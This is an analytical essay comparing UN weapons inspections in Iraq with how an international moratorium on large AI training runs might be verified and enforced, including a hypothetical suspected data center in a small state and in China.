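Inspectors could in principle have achieved the war's aim if it was to remove dangerous weapons, but nothing they reported could have been enough if the aim was to display American power or remake the Middle East. Butt therefore argues that Iraq could have done nothing to avoid war. If that is right, then in the terms of the earlier inequality, Iraq faced the same chance of attack whether or not it complied.

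Leffler thinks Bush used the inspections as a genuine test and decided on war only in January 2003, when Iraq had not fully complied. Michael Mazarr argues that by December 2001 the administration had "irrevocably committed itself" to Saddam Hussein's downfall, although it had made no formal decision. Others date the decision to the spring or summer of 2002. In his own research, Stieb sides with Mazarr and argues that the administration set the bar so high that the inspections were almost bound to fail. As a compromise, he also proposes that officials were so pessimistic about Iraq complying that this amounted to a decision for war.

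New documents may not settle the matter. In October 2001 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to Bush that they needed to "deal with Saddam" but could devise a strategy for later. Leffler reads the correspondence as evidence that neither leader was rushing to war, while Butt sees evidence that they had already agreed on regime change. Leffler relies heavily on interviews with Bush and his advisers, who, as Stieb notes, have an obvious interest in saying that they remained open to peace.

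Leffler and Mazarr agree, however, that the decision became final in January, though Mazarr thinks the administration had committed itself earlier. Iraq's cooperation began to accelerate only at the end of January, and it destroyed its first Al Samoud 2 in March. If the January date is right, Iraq made its most significant concessions after the United States had stopped waiting for them. At the time of the decision, the inspectors had been at work for nine weeks at most, and for much of that time they had no helicopters and no American intelligence.

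The war of 2003 is therefore hard to treat as a fair test of the Carnegie plan. The plan's first condition was never met, because the United States made no binding promise not to attack while inspections were working. Partly as a result, the second condition was not met either. France, Russia and China had voted for Resolution 1441 hoping to keep the decision on war in the Security Council, and they had little reason to support a second resolution that seemed to authorize an attack already being prepared.

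But the failure also points to a problem with the plan itself. Iraq let the inspectors in because it believed Bush might invade, partly because many of his officials plainly wanted to. A president less inclined to war might have kept the promise more reliably but had more trouble frightening Iraq. Mathews needed a government that was ready to invade but just as ready to hold back if Iraq complied, and she offered no way to hold that government to its promise once the troops were in place.

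### A promise to hold back under the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement provides no standing force to escort inspectors, and Article XII contains no promise like the one Mathews wanted. Each member may judge for itself whether an attack is justified, so a country that admitted inspectors would still depend on the restraint of every government able to strike it.

The agreement could bar attacks on a site while inspectors had full access to it. The Executive Council would have to define full access in advance, to avoid a dispute like the one between Boyd and Ackerman. A binding ban would also give a suspected country a reason to let inspectors in before the evidence against it was complete.

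Waiting would cost less than it did in 2003, because a coalition could threaten a data center with missiles or a cyberattack for years without keeping 150,000 soldiers in the desert. The greater time pressure would come from the suspected project. In January 2003 Cirincione and colleagues could argue that delay was safe, because Iraq could hardly run a large weapons factory with inspectors all over the country. A very large cluster of chips, however, could finish a forbidden training run within hours. A coalition could therefore safely promise not to attack only if the owner switched off the suspect chips and inspectors could confirm that they stayed off.

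## Judging whether a state has complied

After the 2003 invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year looking for the weapons that UN inspectors had not found. Its report, which includes *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and never resumed making them. Saddam Hussein ended the nuclear program that year. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, although it kept the Al Hakam factory and, until about 1995, hoped to revive the program.

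Iraq had still not complied. It had built missiles that flew farther than the UN allowed and had plans for others with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometers. Its intelligence service ran undeclared laboratories that tested poisons, including on people. Until the war began, its officials knowingly gave the UN false information about biological agents. The Iraq Survey Group also believed that Saddam Hussein meant to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan and relied partly on prisoners who feared prosecution.

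Whether Iraq had complied therefore depended on what counted as compliance. It had almost no banned weapons left apart from the missiles, but it had not told the whole truth, and it might well have rearmed later. The public case for war rested mainly on the claim that Iraq had banned weapons, and even governments that opposed the war were mostly wrong about that.

### The secret destruction of 1991

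In the spring of 1991, Iraq's weapons scientists recommended full disclosure because they did not think anyone could hide programs with thousands of employees from inspectors who could go anywhere. Hussein Kamel overruled them and decided to declare only what he thought outsiders already knew. Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist at the University of Oslo, gave this account in a lecture that drew on captured Iraqi records and the personal archives of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors. The Iraqis expected the inspections to last months rather than years.

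The plan began to fail in June, when inspectors photographed the calutrons loaded on trucks. Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that it had not declared. Surrendering them would have proved its declaration false, and several officials later said independently that they had feared an attack if they admitted to more. So Iraq destroyed the weapons without inspectors present, by burning them, blowing them up or pouring the chemicals into the ground.

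Iraq also destroyed most of the records that could have confirmed this, according to a 2004 CIA review quoted in Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025). It hid some of the surviving papers because they revealed other violations. For example, the records of how Iraq used and destroyed its missing missile propellant would have cleared it of one charge, but they would also have shown that it had violated the rules by making its own oxidizer, one of the propellant's ingredients.

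After 1991, any material balance for these weapons depended largely on Iraq's own account of what it had destroyed. Inspectors could dig up and count fragments, but this showed only the minimum number destroyed.

Even an occupying army could not fully account for Iraq's biological bombs. Iraq had admitted to 166 filled bombs in August 1995, but the Iraq Survey Group gives the declared number as 157. The group could question the people who had built and destroyed the bombs, and it dug at the destruction site where UN inspectors had already worked. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed at least 132, which left up to 25 of the 157 (16%) unexplained. The missing bombs might have been fragments in the ground, or they might never have existed, since the group also doubted the declared number.

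UNMOVIC wrote that inspectors increasingly expected Iraq to prove it had nothing left, a task the commission called "in many cases a mission impossible". It contrasted Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted to past programs and invited inspectors in. Inspectors accepted those two countries' declarations. South Africa had also destroyed its weapons in secret, dismantling its nuclear bombs before it told anyone about them, but it kept extensive production records and had not spent years lying to inspectors.

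### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's early deception trapped it. Each new admission proved that earlier declarations had been false and made sanctions less likely to be lifted, but continued denial also kept them in place.

In 1995, as UNSCOM's evidence of a biological weapons program grew, Iraqi leaders argued over what to admit. Tariq Aziz wanted to confess so that France and Russia could press for an end to sanctions. Hussein Kamel warned that a confession would reopen every other file, because Iraq had hidden its biological weapons among its chemical declarations. They compromised that July on a partial confession that hardly anyone could believe. In a recording from May, Kamel suggests asking specialists how Iraq could "close" the 17 tons, evidently the gap in its accounting for growth media. This supports UNSCOM's suspicion that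 Iraq was inventing figures to fit the gap.

Iraq's largest disclosure, the boxes of documents at Hussein Kamel's chicken farm, mainly convinced Western analysts that Iraq was very good at hiding things. Their suspicion was reasonable, since the boxes were incomplete and Iraq was still lying about some of its biological work, but it meant that Iraq got no credit for what it had disclosed truthfully. The CIA later decided that the boxes had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995.

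The dilemma worsened in 2002. Early that year, Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. They decided against it because publication might break nonproliferation treaties, expose former suppliers and reveal details of their missiles. According to Braut-Hegghammer, nobody objected that publication would expose a current program. When Iraq wrote its new declaration that autumn, it removed some historical information it had already given the UN, fearing that someone would read it as a new violation.

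Iraq's precautions looked like a cover-up. Iraq ordered officials not to mention nerve gas in any communication, although it had none. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the Security Council with intercepted orders to clean up a site before inspectors arrived. Helfont (2023) reports in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that Iraqi records show officials were worried about residue from a program that had ended long before.

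Saddam Hussein also had trouble getting his own staff to cooperate. In early 2003 the head of the Iraqi agency that dealt with the inspectors spent hours pleading with employees to follow orders, and some still refused. Individuals had hidden weapons documents, including centrifuge designs, sometimes in their gardens. Some hoped to profit from the documents, while others were waiting for the government to fall. The Iraq Survey Group found two cases in which enrichment scientists, apparently acting on their own, had kept documents and technology because they expected the program to resume. An inspector who found such papers would naturally have blamed the government.

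### Was Saddam Hussein bluffing?

A popular explanation is that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons. It gained support after his capture, when he told his FBI interrogator, George Piro, that he feared an Iranian invasion. A US government study then quoted an Iraqi general who described a strategy of "deterrence by doubt". UN inspectors had already suggested something similar to Washington and London in 1992.

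The evidence for a bluff is thin. Helfont writes that scholars have found no trace of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records, and that the general later retracted the claim. Pauly also found no new evidence for a bluff. Iraq had told the world for a decade that it had no such weapons, and Saddam Hussein told his leadership the same in private: "We have nothing; not even one screw." Fear of Iran probably helps explain why he wanted weapons in the future, as the Iraq Survey Group concluded, but it does not show that he was pretending to have them.

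The political scientist Gregory Koblentz offers a better-supported explanation for Iraq's obstruction in the late 1990s. Saddam Hussein had put the Special Security Organization, which guarded him against coups, in charge of hiding weapons. By then, he was protecting that organization rather than an arsenal.

Koblentz's account also helps explain what happened in 2002 and 2003. *The Icarus Trap*, the historian Joseph Stieb's War on the Rocks review of a book by the journalist Steve Coll, describes how bodyguards rushed about and talked over their radios whenever inspectors approached a sensitive site. Coll adds that Saddam Hussein assumed the CIA was all-powerful and already knew he had no weapons. If so, he would have seen little point in working hard to prove it.

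Pauly agrees with much of Braut-Hegghammer's account but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He argues that Iraq held back mainly because its leaders doubted that any disclosure would end the punishment. In August 1991 Saddam Hussein complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and had not received even a piece of bread in return. In fact he was still hiding records and the Al Hakam factory. But in later years he repeatedly told his advisers that Iraq would face sanctions whether or not it let inspectors in.

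These explanations fit different periods. Iraq first lied in 1991 partly to preserve what it could, as the CIA judged in October of that year. The CIA erred by continuing to apply that judgment after Iraq had changed course. From the mid-1990s, the cheater's dilemma and the fear for the leader's safety explain more of Iraq's conduct, and American hostility made both worse. Iraq's conduct was not innocent, but these motives made its obstruction poor evidence of hidden weapons.

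### What a clean inspection is worth

By March 2003 inspectors had made hundreds of visits without finding a stockpile. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why this did not settle the matter. Suppose that someone starts with a belief P that Iraq has hidden weapons, and that each inspection would find them with chance d if they existed. After n inspections that find nothing, the belief should be

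P(1 − d)^n / [P(1 − d)^n + (1 − P)].

If 700 of 1,000 possible Iraqs have hidden weapons, P is 70%. If each inspection has a 2% chance of finding them, the chance that 100 inspections all miss is about 13%. About 93 of the 700 armed Iraqs would pass, along with all 300 disarmed ones, so the estimated probability of hidden weapons falls to 93/393, or about 24%. If each inspection has only a 0.2% chance, about 573 armed Iraqs would pass, and the probability falls only to 66%.

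| Belief before inspections | Chance that one inspection finds the weapons | Belief after 100 clean inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 24% |
| 70% | 0.2% | 66% |
| 95% | 2% | 72% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 94% |

The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the dispute of 2003 fairly well. Someone who doubted, as Perle did, that inspectors could find well-hidden weapons could see 100 clean inspections and hardly change his mind. ElBaradei was looking for a nuclear program, which needs large plants and imported equipment, so his inspections had a much better chance of finding one. The chance of finding a vial of bacteria was close to zero, and an Iraqi official did keep some biological seed stocks until the Iraq Survey Group recovered them.

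The formula also assumes that each inspection is an independent attempt. Inspectors learn little about a bunker they have never heard of from a tenth visit to a monitored factory, so the 968 inspections of 2002 and 2003 amounted to far fewer than 968 independent attempts.

Clean results can even persuade a careful observer that any weapons the target has are well hidden. Suppose an observer starts out 70% sure that the target has weapons, and thinks each inspection's chance of finding them is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%. After 100 clean inspections, the observer should be only about 53% sure that the target has weapons, but 86% sure that any it has are the hard-to-find kind. Another 100 clean inspections would lower the 53% only to about 45%.

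The same rule applies to obstruction. Suppose an armed Iraq had a 90% chance of obstructing inspectors and a disarmed Iraq had a 20% chance. Obstruction should then raise a 70% belief that Iraq was armed to 91%. But if Koblentz is right, a disarmed Iraq would have behaved almost as badly to protect its leader. If its chance of obstructing was 80% instead of 20%, the belief rises only to 72%. American analysts knew that Iraq was obstructing inspectors, but they wrongly assumed that a government with no weapons would have behaved very differently.

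### Attacking a state that is not arming

A government may go to war without being certain that the weapons it fears exist. Suppose it expects hidden weapons to eventually do it harm L and a war to do it harm W, and it puts the probability that the weapons exist at b. On a crude calculation, it attacks if bL is greater than W. If the war would do half as much harm as the weapons, it attacks when b is above 50%. A government that put b at 66% would then invade, and one that put it at 24% would keep inspecting, even if both had read the same reports. By its own estimate, the government that invaded would have about a one in three chance of attacking a country that has no weapons.

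The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva that the United States invaded Iraq mainly to stop a suspected nuclear program, which it expected to shift the balance of power quickly toward Iraq. Their wider theory explains how such a war can be fought against a state that is not arming. If a rival could see whether the state was building weapons, the threat of attack would deter the state and no war would follow. But if the state can build weapons in secret, and they would greatly change the balance of power, the rival may not dare to wait for proof. The rival also can't promise to hold back, because the state would then be tempted to arm. So it sometimes attacks on suspicion, and some of those attacks are mistakes.

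Butt (2019) objects that we know weapons were the public case for war, but not that they mattered to the Bush administration. He also argues that the theory, especially its treatment of uncertainty, doesn't fit the run-up to the war. His objection is strong for 2003, since there is evidence that the administration committed itself to war early. But whatever Bush wanted, the logic of mistaken preventive war would apply to any government that sincerely feared a hidden program and could not rule one out.

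It applies especially to an AI moratorium, because Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence could kill everyone. The larger L is, the smaller the suspicion that would justify an attack. Suppose a coalition thinks a secret project would do 100 times as much harm as a strike on it. It would then attack if it thought the chance that the project existed was above 1%. If it began with a 5% suspicion and each inspection had a 2% chance of finding the project if it existed, it would need 82 clean inspections to get below that threshold. If each inspection had only a 0.2% chance, it would need 825. Under the draft agreement's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, 82 inspections would take about four years and 825 would take about 41.

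Intelligence and the monitoring of declared sites would shorten those times. But inspections could rarely satisfy a coalition that multiplied probability by harm in this way, and an innocent country could not make itself safe. The draft agreement requires "credible evidence" before an attack, which is a better rule if it means specific evidence of a project. The agreement should state explicitly that a gap in the records is not enough. This carries a risk, since a real project might leave no other evidence.

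### Who has to prove what under a moratorium

The draft agreement already divides the burden of proof implicitly. It puts the burden on owners of declared chips, who must switch the chips off if the Technical Body cannot verify what the chips are doing. But a member that wants to use Protective Actions must point to credible evidence against the target. This division is sensible because an owner can produce logs and open a building to inspectors, while nobody can produce evidence that a secret data center does not exist.

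For declared chips, proof would be a complete record of their use, which inspectors could check against sensor readings and by rerunning some of the work. Even small gaps would matter, because 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in 28 hours, or 0.3% of a year. A data center of that size that accounted for 99% of its computing would still leave enough unexplained for three such runs. A logging failure over one long weekend could leave a gap that nobody could ever close, as Iraq's bonfires did.

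The coalition should set the penalty for such a failure in advance. For example, it could put the data center under closer watch for a year or keep some of its chips switched off. A fixed penalty would give owners a reason to protect their logs, and the coalition would not have to treat every lost file as a secret training run.

Deleted models would pose a similar problem, because an empty disk does not show that a company kept no copy. Supervised deletion would at least give inspectors the training logs and a chance to ask who had access. The draft requires inspectors to certify that chips have been destroyed, but they could not do the same for software.

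Compliance with a ban on research is even harder to judge, because a government cannot prove that none of its scientists is working on a forbidden idea, and it may not know. The accuser would therefore have to carry almost the whole burden of proof and name a team, a document or an experiment. A coalition that instead asked governments to prove a negative would repeat the demand that UNMOVIC called "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

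How much doubt to accept is a political choice. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspectors.

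Daley applies this to a milder agreement than a moratorium, in which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor them. The two would also agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. He warns that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Better analysis of monitoring data would catch more violations, but it would also reveal more of the owner's secrets. If the owner restricted the data, some doubt would remain, and opponents at home could use it to demand still more access.

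The same pressure built up over Iraq. In *The Icarus Trap*, Stieb suggests that at some point in the 1990s the United States could probably have declared a 95% victory, ended the inspections and eased sanctions. Ritter, a former inspector, made a related argument in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (2000). Under a qualitative standard, inspectors judge whether a country still has a usable capability instead of counting every item. Iraq could have met that standard for chemical and nuclear weapons, though its missiles and its hopes of rearming would still have called for monitoring.

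A moratorium could use a qualitative standard for chips by ignoring discrepancies too small to support a superintelligence project. Eight missing chips would be too few, but 8,000 might be enough. The threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved, and governments that fear extinction may refuse to tolerate any missing chips. If so, they should admit that no country can meet their demand, and they should not call it a test of compliance.

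### Amnesty for late disclosure

Iraq's leaders had reason to think that telling the truth would hurt them more than continuing to lie. An amnesty could make honesty the safer choice. A government that revealed a hidden cluster before inspectors found it would have to surrender the chips and admit inspectors, but it would face no sanctions for the earlier lie and no attack over what it had disclosed.

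A coalition can set the consequences of a confession in advance, though it cannot promise to keep trusting a government that has just confessed. If those consequences were mild enough that many governments corrected their declarations, including governments that had made honest mistakes, each correction would also look less damning.

The Iraqi record suggests that an amnesty would work best on governments that expect to be caught. Iraq's admissions were broadest in August 1995, when nobody in Baghdad was sure what Hussein Kamel would say. Officials listed the programs he knew about, noted whether Iraq had declared each one, and then disclosed them. Pauly concludes that sharing knowledge with a target produces concessions, but Iraq also tailored its declarations to whatever UNSCOM revealed. An inspectorate could avoid this by telling a government that an informant had come forward, but not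 what the informant had revealed, and by offering the amnesty at the same time.

The amnesty should cover individuals too. An engineer who kept a copy of a banned model at home could then hand it over without going to prison, and the coalition would not automatically treat the copy as proof of a government plot. This would matter most in countries where officials cannot fully control their own companies and laboratories.

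An amnesty that never expired would encourage cheating, since a government could train a model in secret and confess once it had what it wanted. A short period of full amnesty at the start, perhaps the 120 days that the draft allows for registering clusters, would avoid most of this problem. After that, confessing could still reduce the penalty but not remove it. Hidden chips are easier to deal with, because a government that surrenders them no longer has them. With a finished model, the coalition would have to decide whether to forgive a government that might still have a copy.

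## Applying the procedure to a suspected data center

The draft agreement has a step for almost every stage of a dispute over hidden chips. A hypothetical case shows how long the steps take and where they end. Suppose an engineer tells the Coalition Technical Body that a member government has put 10,000 H100 chips in an unregistered building and is about to start training a large model. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost roughly $310 million. The engineer is right, but nobody else can be sure of that.

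The outcome depends mostly on which country has the data center. The case below places it first in a small state with no nuclear weapons or powerful protector, then in China. A data center in the United States would lead to much the same result as one in China, with the roles reversed.

### What the chips could do in the meantime

Another member that wants an explanation notifies the accused government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. Scher and colleagues adapted this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they think even five may be too long. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The draft gives the Council no deadline, so this example assumes two days. The accused government then has 24 hours to open the site, so inspectors get in eight days after the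 complaint.

According to the draft, sixteen H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 H100s perform about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If training starts when the complaint arrives, it passes the limit of 10^24 FLOP after 28 hours, before the government has to acknowledge the complaint. By the time the government's answer is due, the chips have performed 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025.

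The draft also sets a lower cap, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that predate the agreement. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need for training runs of different sizes. It assumes that chips work together equally well at every scale, so it understates the time the largest cluster would need.

| Size of training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
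|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (limit for further training of older models) | 28 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (limit for new models) | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 117 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 years | 117 days | 12 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32 years | 3 years | 117 days |

Iraq's delays were very long by this measure. UNSCOM's inspectors waited outside the irrigation ministry for 18 hours in 1996, enough time for 10,000 chips to complete almost two-thirds of a forbidden run. The same chips could have performed about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP during the 17 days at the Ministry of Agriculture, and ten times that during the six months of argument over the presidential sites.

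Crossing 10^24 FLOP would probably not be dangerous in itself. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 algorithms, because nobody knows where the danger begins. Inspectors who arrived on the eighth day would be too late to prevent a violation but probably early enough to prevent a superintelligence. The same chips would need 117 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which leaves time for diplomacy, although nobody knows whether a run of that size would be dangerous either.

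That margin would shrink if algorithms kept improving despite the ban on research. If the computation needed for a given result kept falling by a factor of three each year, as it has in the past, a 117-day run would take 13 days after two years and about a day and a half after four.

Article II of the draft nevertheless presumes that any unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. An accuser would therefore have to prove only that the run took place, not its purpose. This presumption is a sensible basis for demanding an inspection but a poor one for an air strike, because it would cover a company that merely repeated the training of DeepSeek-V3. The coalition could keep 10^24 as the threshold for inspections and set a higher one for attacks.

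### A small state without a protector

If a member believed the engineer, it would do better to skip the request for an explanation and immediately ask for a challenge inspection, which the draft allows. That would save five days and give the government less time to copy or delete files. Neither Washington nor Beijing protects this state, so they would have little reason to disagree, and the Council might approve the inspection within a day.

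The government might refuse even if the engineer were wrong, for instance because its security service used the same building. Iraq had similar reasons for keeping inspectors out of some sites. A refusal would not by itself justify an attack under Article XII, so the coalition would have to rely on the engineer's account and any supporting evidence, such as sales records or satellite pictures of new cooling equipment.

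Sanctions would work slowly. The state cannot make advanced chips, and AI chips typically last only a few years, so an export ban would eventually end the project. But the ban would not stop the 10,000 chips already running, and Iraq held out under a much broader embargo for more than twelve years. The draft lets members act sooner when time is short, so they would probably announce sanctions and threaten an attack in the same week.

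Article XII also permits cyberattacks, so the attack would not have to begin with bombs. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition could shut down most data centers without much harm to the surroundings. A training run is more fragile than a buried stock of shells because it needs thousands of chips with steady power and cooling for days.

The government would most likely open the building before any attack came. Iraq backed down under such a threat in November 1998, and so did Syria in 2013, although Russia spoke for both of them on the Security Council. This state would have nobody to speak for it on the Executive Council. The procedure would then end without an attack, with the chips under the coalition's control.

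The coalition might still not have the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and fits on one portable drive. The government would have had at least a day's notice to copy it elsewhere, and officials who search cars at the gate cannot stop a transfer over the internet.

If the state had never joined the agreement, it would not owe anyone an explanation or an inspection, but Article XII would still apply to it. Critics object that this is wrong, because a poor country might be training a model to search for medicines, and foreign governments would threaten to bomb it unless it stopped, under a treaty it never signed. The draft partly answers them by letting the Technical Body authorize larger runs for medical technology and other uses it considers safe. But a government would have to join to get such a permit, so its choice to join would not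 be entirely free.

### The same building in China

Because the Technical Body must share everything with both founding members, China would see the engineer's report as soon as the United States did. The United States asks for an explanation. China acknowledges the request on time and answers on the fifth day that the building is a military weather-forecasting center. This claim may be hard to disprove, because the draft provides for lighter monitoring of sensitive sites.

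The United States then asks for a challenge inspection, and China votes against it, which ends the formal procedure about a week after the complaint. The Executive Council also needs China's agreement to find a violation, so it cannot call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

The United States could still act alone. Under the draft, governments would normally approve chip sales between members, so Washington would have some trade to cut off. But China has a growing chip industry and could keep the suspected cluster running in the meantime. Article XII would also allow an American attack if the evidence were credible. But Beijing would have good reason to doubt that any president would order one over an engineer's report, so the threat would have little effect.

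The United States' remaining option is to threaten to stop complying with the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. China would know this, and if it valued the American halt, it would have a reason to let inspectors in voluntarily, or at least to offer other evidence about the building. But carrying out this threat would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

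### How these targets differ from Iraq

Iraq had just lost a war when it accepted inspections, and it could not sell its oil until it disarmed. The United States and China are rich, have nuclear weapons, and could each do the other great harm. In the earlier inequality, (p − p0)H + qR > C, the chance p that China would be attacked for refusing an inspection is close to zero. The first term is therefore also close to zero, however destructive an attack would be. China would comply only to gain qR, which here is mainly the value it places on a continued American halt.

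Some countries would also give up much more than others by complying. Iraq had to give up its weapons entirely, but under the draft, the owner of a large declared data center could keep the chips where they are and go on running existing models. A country that only uses AI would therefore lose fairly little, while one that leads the field would have to give up its lead.

Another difference is that AI chips have many uses. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not deeply embedded in the economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centers and no economy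 would depend on it yet. They concede that distributed training or much better algorithms could change this.

Katzke and Futerman's argument applies less well to the draft's limit. A thousand chips can pass 10^24 FLOP in twelve days, and a cluster of that size could belong to an ordinary company. Inspectors would have to examine what the chips were doing, which would expose more of the owner's secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite a finding that arms control is rare because checks thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to endanger the country being checked.

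Attacking a commercial data center could also cut off customers who have no part in the dispute. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that drones struck three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, during the fighting in the Middle East. It calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers. The attacks show that armed forces will hit data centers in wartime, but they provide little evidence about whether a strike can enforce a limit on training.

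The most important difference from Iraq may be that a trained model could survive an attack on the data center, so an inspection that came late might not succeed. UNSCOM could permanently destroy a chemical shell years after Iraq had filled it. Scher and colleagues stress that a halt must come before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterward governments would have to control both the training of new models and the use of that one.

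A strike in the middle of a training run might not erase the work, because developers save partly trained versions of a model as they go so that they can resume after a breakdown. A government with a saved version and other chips could continue elsewhere. The strike would delay the run by roughly the time needed to replace the chips. A small state under an effective export ban might never replace them, while China could probably replace 10,000 quickly.

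### Would a great power give in?

The idea of enforcing a halt by bombing predates the draft agreement. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called on governments to track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He wrote that if a country outside his proposed agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

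Critics reply that a nuclear power would refuse any such ultimatum. If China ordered the United States to shut down its AI companies within six months or lose their data centers, hardly anyone in Washington would recommend giving in. China might be bluffing, and giving in could invite more demands, both from China and from other countries that saw the threat work. The United States would more likely move its chips somewhere safer and speed up its research, perhaps hoping that AI would help defend it. After six months, China would have to back down or attack a nuclear power.

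This objection is very strong when one government makes a sudden demand of another. It is weaker when both have signed a treaty that provides for the demand, because accepting an inspection would then mean keeping a promise that the other side is also keeping. But a nuclear power that never joined the treaty would still be in the position the critics describe. The 1962 deal over Cuba is a partial counterexample, since the Soviet Union withdrew missiles under American pressure. However, those missiles were on another country's soil, and the Soviet Union received a promise in return and did not have to admit American inspectors to its own laboratories.

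Advocates answer that compliance would come mainly from fear of superintelligence. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines a coalition of six powers, including the United States, China and Russia, whose leaders are convinced that they will survive only if nobody builds superintelligence and make clear that they would act in self-defense. Even a leader who disagreed, it argues, probably wouldn't want to test such a coalition. This argument is persuasive for a small state, but it doesn't address the case where the leader who disagrees governs one of the six powers.

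The same page says that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them, because it understands that nobody would win a nuclear war. Fear has helped prevent the use of those weapons, but a moratorium has to prevent the technology from being built, and neither fear nor sanctions stopped North Korea from building its weapons.

Shared fear would probably make violations rarer, but the procedure matters when a member suspects that a government does not share that fear, or no longer does. A halt could continue for decades and outlast every leader who agreed to it.

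Katzke and Futerman give a more formal reason for optimism. They think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, but doesn't want to hold back alone. Many people instead treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's view, even winning the race would be worse than a mutual halt, because the winner might lose control of its superintelligence, or whoever ran the project might end up with more power than the winner's government.

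In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a government thinks there is a chance t that its rival is complying, holding back is worth 10t on average and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Holding back is better whenever t is above one in nine, or about 11%. Because this threshold is so low, even quite poor verification could hold the agreement together. They therefore expect little need for enforcement and suggest that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

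The result depends heavily on the 2 points for racing alone. If that value is w, the government holds back only when t is above 1/(11 − w).

| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival is complying |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.8 | 83% |
| Above 10 | No confidence is high enough |

A leader who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly bring supremacy belongs near the bottom of the table, and if racing alone is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections make the most difference at values just below 10. Suppose the United States values racing alone at 9 and holds back because it is 60% confident that China is complying. If China then vetoes an inspection and American confidence falls to 40%, the United States does better by racing, so the veto ends the halt even though neither side has made a threat.

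Katzke and Futerman also describe how a government might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. To prevent this, inspections would have to bring the 20% below 10%, which is harder than the low threshold in their illustration suggests.

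Their optimism about enforcement is also hard to reconcile with another part of their argument. They expect that a country building a superintelligence might provoke an attack, because its rivals would fear losing their ability to deter it with nuclear weapons. If so, force still helps to keep the peace, even though nobody uses it to get inspectors into a data center. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a world that relies entirely on such threats, with each country ready to sabotage its rivals' AI projects. Barnett and Scher argue that this world is stable only while governments can observe and sabotage one another's projects. Security would have to be tight enough to keep terrorists out but loose enough to let rival spies in. They rate the risk of war as high in that world and low under an agreed halt.

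### Pressure without an attack

The draft gathers most chips into declared data centers, which gives the two powers another source of pressure. Scher and colleagues write that such chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable, which makes the threat to disable them more believable. Gathering chips does not help anyone enter the engineer's unregistered building, but it would let each government threaten the other's registered data centers, which would matter a great deal to the other's economy.

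Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in declared clusters that let either side permanently shut off the other's chips. New chips could require a license that several governments must keep renewing. The two powers could also move important data centers to third countries, which could confiscate them if an owner withdrew. The draft does allow remote shutdown as one way of monitoring chips, but gives that power to the Executive Council, where the accused government would have a veto.

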